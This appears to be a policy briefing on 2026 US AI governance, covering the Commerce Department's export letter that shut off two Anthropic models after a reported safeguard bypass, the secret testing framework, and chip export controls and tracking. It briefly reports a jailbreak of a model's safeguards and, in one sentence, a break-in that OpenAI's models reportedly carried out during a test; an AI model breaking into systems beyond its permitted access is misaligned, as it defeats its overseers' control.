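On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company switched off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. The federal government did this without a new law. None of the European or state cases was nearly as fast or as far-reaching.

### From a voluntary order to a compulsory letter

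In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and the White House began drafting an executive order in response. President Trump called off a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI.

He signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose.

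Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model. The order sets no limit on how long they can have it to themselves and doesn't define a trusted partner. The text is therefore much looser than the 30-day review before public release that press reports often described.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

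According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it blocked access for all of them.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that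 the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, which many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic's account is more detailed and lists the models it tested, but the company was defending its own product. The government appears not to have published its evidence.

Talks followed, and on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and applied to a product that had been on sale for three days when they began.

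### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5's users then get their answer from an older model.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Their verdict on the earlier set is odd, because the head of the same department had just signed an order treating that set as inadequate.

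The company also made four promises to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and lend them technical staff during testing.
- It will tell them quickly about serious *jailbreaks*, meaning techniques that get around a model's safeguards.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

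Anthropic also began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that other tools don't offer, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, and is easy to learn about. The June bypass would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's description of it is right.

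The new classifier is good evidence of the government's leverage. Anthropic thought the bypass was minor, so without the order it would have had little reason to annoy paying customers by refusing more of their harmless requests. It introduced the classifier for customers everywhere in under three weeks. The four promises are weaker evidence, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and says the promises partly reflect that work. The order produced a delay and a stricter filter, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company retrained Fable 5 itself.

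### A private letter with a worldwide effect

Most export controls are public rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and usually invites comments before adding to the list. BIS can skip this process by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, and a public rule often follows. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

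Lawyers could only guess which powers the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

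The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the letter applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

The order was also new in controlling access to a model. The Biden administration had written a rule on model weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model, but the Trump administration dropped it. Its letter to Anthropic named the two models themselves and treated access to them as an export, although a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House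 of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's case for applying the order to foreigners inside the United States depends on the "deemed export" doctrine. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in Chicago, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the central issue as whether answering a question "releases" the technology behind the answer, and concludes that this would be a considerable stretch.

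The Commerce Department could reply that people can copy a model through its answers. In *distillation*, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the export rules don't count giving someone the finished program as a deemed export.

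Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein suggested a different theory, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. The letter's published text doesn't fit this theory well, because it imposes the licence requirement on the models and doesn't mention particular outputs.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, apparently before any judge had ruled on them, and no decision on the merits seems to have followed. The government's legal theory therefore remains untested, and it could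 try the same theory again.

### OpenAI's limited launch and the secret framework

OpenAI changed its plans without receiving an order. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested this and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the government had vetted the partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

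OpenAI gave the reason for the delay itself on the day of the launch, whereas outsiders usually have to infer why a developer delayed a model, as GovAI's researchers did for Europe. It is less clear why OpenAI agreed to a limited launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI said a limited launch was the best path to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Both explanations could be true, since a company might be keener to help design a process after watching a competitor lose its best product.

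The delay didn't affect what OpenAI did with the model internally, because deciding when the public gets a model gives officials no control over experiments in the laboratory. On 16 July, eight days after the reported approval, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6, had carried out during a test.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

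Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government produced 132 pages, which the AI critic Marcus thought revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The unresolved issues listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second issue matters to any ally that wants to test American models before release.

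### Is this licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right think the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models in all but name. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the government's steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. The president's officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

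*What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technology and markets, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. For example, in explaining why the controls were lifted, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026), but another developer could hardly prepare for a test like that.

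The administration's denial is in Section 3(c) of the June order, which rules out reading the framework as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The denial and the letter, ten days apart, are therefore consistent on paper.

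"Licensing" fits some of these events better than others. It was accurate for Anthropic, because the letter required a licence, though only for foreign nationals. OpenAI received a request, which it could have refused at some risk. Events since August are hard to classify while the framework is secret. For an advocacy group, the label matters less than whether officials can stop a release when they want to, and in June they showed that they could.

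### Washington as a venue

The main advantage of this route is speed. The letter came three days after Fable 5's release. By comparison, the European Commission had used its new powers over frontier models for four months without restricting any model.

Unlike most safety laws, export controls can also restrict a developer's internal use of its models, because its foreign staff need a licence too. The letter therefore affected use inside Anthropic, where the EU's authority is in doubt. Unfortunately, it restricted people by nationality instead of by the danger of what they were doing. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government seems to have recognised this risk, because its letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5.

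A future order may not have the same worldwide effect. If developers now build a reliable check on nationality, the order would leave the model running for Americans and cut off access for the rest of the world. That might suit an official worried about Chinese spies, but it would do much less about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for advocates. They can read the European Code of Practice, comment on drafts and complain when a company breaks it. In Washington, the threshold for a covered model is classified and the framework is unpublished. Just Security notes that the June order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. It expects the arrangement to favour large companies with good access to the White House. Those companies could become "trusted partners" while smaller rivals struggle to catch up.

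Amazon's part in the case shows that bringing a specific technical finding to senior officials can work. The government acted within days. Few advocacy groups have researchers who can find a weakness in a frontier model, and fewer have Amazon's access. A group with both could have more influence in Washington this way than through years of legislative work, but it would have no control over the remedy and might not like it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government relies on emergency controls and private pressure because it has no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate response when it finds a problem.

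The power is also easy to use against political opponents. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models and had labelled it a "supply chain risk". When the export letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Just Security noted that the earlier label led some observers to speculate that the government was targeting the company. The Center for American Progress imagines worse uses, in which a president could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release, or hold back one company's product while approving a competitor's.

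Some evidence suggests a political motive, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration but also had to hold back a model, for 12 days, and the complaint about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's own investors. However, the government publicly shut down two Anthropic models but only politely asked OpenAI to hold one back, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a decision was motivated by safety or by a grudge, which would be a problem even if every decision so far had been made in good faith.

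A single official can issue such an order and can also withdraw it. Anthropic's classifier and promises remained after the controls ended, but the promises are voluntary. Stratfor warned at the time that restricting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. An administration that came to agree could stop asking for delays without telling anyone.

### The slower route through Congress

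A statute could fix most of these defects, and people who disagree on most other things have called for one. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress wants the executive to have a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. After 18 days under the controls, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

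Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar request two days before the letter. Hendrix (2026) reports in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block a model with unacceptable risks, along with protection against political favouritism.

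Several bills would cover parts of this. The AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to maintain the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut off an advanced model in an emergency. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. California's vetoed SB 1047 contained a similar duty.

Moran has separately introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents. For the most serious incidents, the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress. The bill's reporting duty is broader than the one in California's SB 53 and would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

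The Center for American Progress also names the Frontier Act as an early attempt at rules for frontier models. The two drafts that would override state AI laws, one from Obernolte and Trahan in the House and one from the Senate in September, also contain safety duties. The Senate draft comes closest to providing a legal basis for an order like the one in June, because it would let the government block unsafe models.

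On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June order would almost certainly have failed that test if Anthropic was right about how minor the bypass was. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

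Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky *training*. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His proposals would apply while models are being developed, a stage that the June letter, the GPT-5.6 delay and most market access rules barely affect.

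Sacks, who still advises the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable in general. A large developer can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one, and Anthropic did circulate a bill that safety advocates found too weak. But the worry applies less to the waiting period, which would most affect the companies with the strongest models. Sacks had also defended the June letter, which gave officials more discretion over a developer than Amodei's plan would.

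Amodei's proposals had not been adopted by early December 2026, and none of the bills appears to have become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. While sponsors redraft their bills, advocates will have a chance to seek a federal duty on internal testing or training, but President Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

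## US chip export controls: what they change, and for whom

Three bills on AI chip exports are close to becoming law, while bills on the safety of AI models wait in Congress. Members of both parties find it easier to agree on keeping chips from China than on how American developers should use them. The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022. No government has used another chokepoint in AI for as long or on as large a scale, so the US record gives advocates some idea of what control over supply can achieve.

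### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, which the field calls *compute*. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, and any number of people can use the copies at once, but a chip is a physical object. They named four properties that make compute governable:

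- It is *detectable*. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
- It is *excludable*. A supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas it is very hard to take back an algorithm once people have copied it.
- It is *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and estimate the number of operations in a training run, as the EU and California do in their thresholds.
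- Its *supply is concentrated*. Only a few firms design the chips, fabricate them or make the most advanced lithography machines.

A government could use these properties in three ways. It could learn who can build powerful systems, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs. It could steer compute towards some projects and away from others. And it could enforce safety rules, because a developer can't train a large model without chips. Sastry and colleagues thought that existing measures, including export controls, "only scratch the surface" of what was possible. The 19 authors, five of whom listed OpenAI as an employer, disagreed about which further measures would be desirable.

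Chips are only partly excludable. A supplier can withhold a chip from a customer, but whoever gets the chip can rent its computing time to someone on another continent. Much of the recent history of the controls is about this problem.

### How the controls work

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, decides which chips need a licence mainly by how powerful they are. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip when it came out in 2020, scores

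312 × 16 = 4,992,

so it needs a licence. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, has a peak speed of 148 trillion operations per second and scores about 2,370. The newer H200 scores about 15,800.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all of them, which is close to a ban, but an exporter has a real chance when the review is "case by case". The government can therefore close or reopen a market without changing the list of controlled chips.

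Controls on goods shipped from the United States would achieve little by themselves, because TSMC makes nearly all the best chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. If a company in Shanghai designs an AI processor and orders it from TSMC, the finished chip would go straight from Taiwan to China, but US law can still cover it because the factory uses American machines and software. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need permission to deal with. From then on, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, any chip factory needed an American licence before sending chips to them. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it depends on American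 equipment and customers.

### Four years of changes

The first controls on AI chips came in 2022, three years after the first on chipmaking equipment. The government strengthened them in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It did so partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just inside the limits. In November 2023 the government also began to require licences for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

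In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the "diffusion rule", which capped exports of compute to most countries in the world. Companies could get chips more easily if they accepted certain security standards. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The administration was also promoting exports by then, and that month it announced a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

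Policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, although the chip scored well below the threshold. A few months later the government relented. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the much stronger H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, with conditions such as the chip already being on sale in the United States (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

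Meanwhile, the government was tightening the rules on Chinese companies abroad. The end of the diffusion rule had left some exporters unsure whether they still needed licences for these companies' foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using the chips they already had.

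On 16 November BIS moved to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on rented chips in foreign data centres (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its interim rule requires data centres and exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences.

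As of early December 2026, exporters can apply to sell China chips up to about the level of the H200, and BIS will consider each application. Anything stronger, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, still faces a presumption of denial. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, and new restrictions on foreign data centres are being phased in. However, Nvidia no longer sells even the H200s it has licences for, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

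### What Chinese developers can still get

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American competitors. China has only about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, but a larger share of the chips. Its chips are therefore less powerful on average, as one would expect if the controls were keeping out the best ones. Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

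Epoch AI's figure is based on where chips are located, but Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that companies that can't legally buy leading Nvidia processors have been able to rent time on them abroad. It is too early to know how much of this the November rule will stop.

Some chips also reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The largest case in the news involves Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips. Johnson reports that some of these chips may have gone to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If a tenth of those reached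 China, the 30,000 chips would be enough for a large training cluster. Nobody has publicly established the real number, and Huang insists that Nvidia obeyed the export laws and did not knowingly divert chips to China.

Chinese companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, but their use of these methods is evidence that the controls have an effect. They would have little reason to pay middlemen or use data centres in Malaysia if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home.

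### How much of the gap is due to the controls?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones. If compute alone determined progress, the gap would probably be much larger. Egan cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, as algorithms improve. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American competitor's compute and knows all the same methods. It can match the competitor's model once the compute required has fallen tenfold, which takes

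8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

This is only a rough guide, because a country's share of the world's compute doesn't determine the size of any one company's biggest training run. Still, 27 months is far longer than the actual delay, so Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways. They can read published research, copy approaches that others have shown to work, and train on an American model's answers, which is called distillation.

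DeepSeek's R1 is the example people most often cite against the controls. It came out in January 2025, a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and performed about as well. But DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and sold legally in China until officials tightened the limits a year later. R1 is therefore better evidence about the loose first version of the controls than about the current one. In July 2025, Egan expected the gap between US and Chinese models to widen as the controls took hold, but it has not obviously done so.

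The gap has other causes too. Chinese AI firms earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they couldn't match American spending on chips even in a free market. The United States was also ahead before the controls began. The controls have probably made the gap larger than it would have been, but nobody can measure well by how much.

The controls may also have drawbacks that appear later. Huang has long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers, whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do, according to a New York Times report cited in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so it would have pursued independence from American suppliers anyway. But a captive home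 market does help its chipmakers, and if they catch up, the United States will lose its chokepoint on China's chip supply.

### Congress, Nvidia and the tracking of chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with US technology, so they affect foreign manufacturers as well as American ones. This gives Washington influence over who can buy advanced chips, and makes it an important place for advocacy on access to computing power. The Netherlands and Japan also matter because they are home to major makers of chipmaking equipment and set their own export controls.

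Accounts of Jensen Huang's position at Nvidia differ because it changed twice in a fortnight. On 17 November, Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang will face three House committees behind closed doors*, reported that Nvidia's board was said to have ruled out his return. The board then reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. He is again Nvidia's president and chief executive. On 1 December he answered House members' questions in private for 12 hours. They complained that he often said he didn't know or couldn't remember, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026).

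The scandal drew attention to the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would make it harder to smuggle chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably check whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose the mechanism, such as software, hardware or inspections.

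One option is to have the chip answer a signal, or "ping", from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time it takes to get an answer puts a limit on how far away the chip can be. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and a round trip between them takes at least

2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler could delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer. But the method requires a secret key inside the chip, so that another computer can't answer in its place.

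The bill's inspection option calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Inspections would need to be random or at very short notice.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them. His account comes from an MIT Technology Review interview summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is the only source for this, has nothing in writing and wants the bill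 to pass. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later makes his account more believable. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. The tool estimates location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also promised to apply the new remote-access rules worldwide and to hire a chief compliance officer, and asked Congress to give those rules a firmer legal basis.

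This is good evidence that pressure from Congress works on a chipmaker. Nvidia had introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 but let customers decide whether to use it until lawmakers were about to question Huang. The scandal, which no advocate could have planned, also contributed. The tool still monitors only just over 100,000 chips, a fifth of what the Emirates alone could import in a year under the 2025 deal. And a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it.

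Congress now plans to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking tools. Lawmakers had been trying to add the three measures since July, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

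On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not yet passed the package on 5 December, and in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar proposal removed from the defence bill at a late stage.

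### Chips on condition of safety

All of these controls depend on who the buyer is and where the chips will be, not on how carefully the buyer develops AI. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would face the same restrictions as one that did no testing, and an American developer could keep buying Blackwell chips after abandoning its safety framework.

Supporters can still argue that denying chips to China helps safety indirectly. If American developers are well ahead, they can delay a risky model without a Chinese company overtaking them. But the controls don't require anyone to use a lead that way, and a lead of a few months leaves little room for delay. A chip shortage also gives Chinese companies no reason to test more, especially since safety tests use compute too.

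The United States has attached conditions to chip exports before. In 2024 it gave approved foreign data centres an easier way to get chips if they met strict standards of physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The diffusion rule extended this idea by offering chips to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). King & Spalding describes the rule's data centre authorisations as subject to security standards and quotas. These conditions were mainly meant to protect chips and models from theft. A data centre could have met them with guards and vetted staff while a tenant trained a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

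Companies will probably accept quite demanding conditions to get chips. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at an American hardware company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get his company's customers approved, "by all means, we're going to do it", even though he complained that honest customers faced a new layer of compliance.

Making access to chips conditional on safety would require several things that don't exist yet. The most basic is legal authority. Export controls don't apply when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Texas, and most new compute stays in the United States, so Congress would have to pass a law on domestic sales or use. The government would also need a standard for safe development and competent people to judge whether a developer meets it. And because most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone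 else, cloud companies would have to check their customers and cut off those that didn't meet the standard.

Cutting off new deliveries would take time to affect a developer that already has plenty of chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to restrict chips already in use. Hardware could limit how many chips work together, authorities could disable chips remotely, or a large training run could require the agreement of several parties. Some of the ideas they survey still need fundamental research.

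Foster has proposed something close to this. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced AI chips, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. His aim seems to be to stop smuggling, but the licence could carry other conditions. For example, a developer renting 100,000 chips in Texas might have to renew its licence every three months, with each renewal requiring an outside evaluation of its latest model, released or not. If the developer refused the evaluation, the chips would stop working together when the licence ran out. Such a rule would apply during training, which conditions on sales barely affect. Shaping Foster's bill may be more useful for an advocacy group than campaigning for another restriction on China.

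One serious objection to a rule on large clusters is that better algorithms would weaken it over time. If the compute needed for a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch it, which would subject more and more ordinary companies to the rule. Another objection is that the rule would miss specialised models that can be dangerous with little compute, for example in biology.

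Monitoring what developers compute could expose private data and trade secrets. Buyers abroad might also switch to Chinese chips that the US government can't disable. Developers in the United States are less likely to switch because they have few good alternatives to chips under American control.

 

A government that can switch off a developer's chips could use that power against a company it dislikes. Critics had the same worry about the June order against Anthropic. Sastry and colleagues recommend applying controls only to industrial-scale compute, only where the risk justifies acting before any harm occurs, and with procedural safeguards. In a licensing law, those safeguards could include published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a quick appeal to a court. They would make the power slower to use, which is a real drawback if a model is dangerous, but without them developers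 would have good grounds to fight the law.

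## The Netherlands and ASML: an ally with a chokepoint

American controls on finished chips would matter much less if Chinese factories could make equally good ones. A shortage of machines from the Dutch company ASML is one of the main things holding them back. The Netherlands has no frontier developer, but every leading developer depends on chips made with ASML's machines. An advocacy group making no progress in Washington might wonder whether the Dutch government could use ASML to win concessions from OpenAI or Google.

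### What ASML makes

A lithography machine projects light from a mask, a kind of stencil, onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. The light hardens or softens the photoresist in the pattern of the mask. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the silicon underneath, strips off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer. Printing smaller circuits requires light with a shorter wavelength.

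ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, DUV immersion machines can make chips from the "40-nanometre" generation down to "7-nanometre", while EUV machines make "5-nanometre" chips and below. These generation names don't measure any particular part of the chip. The leading AI chips need EUV machines.

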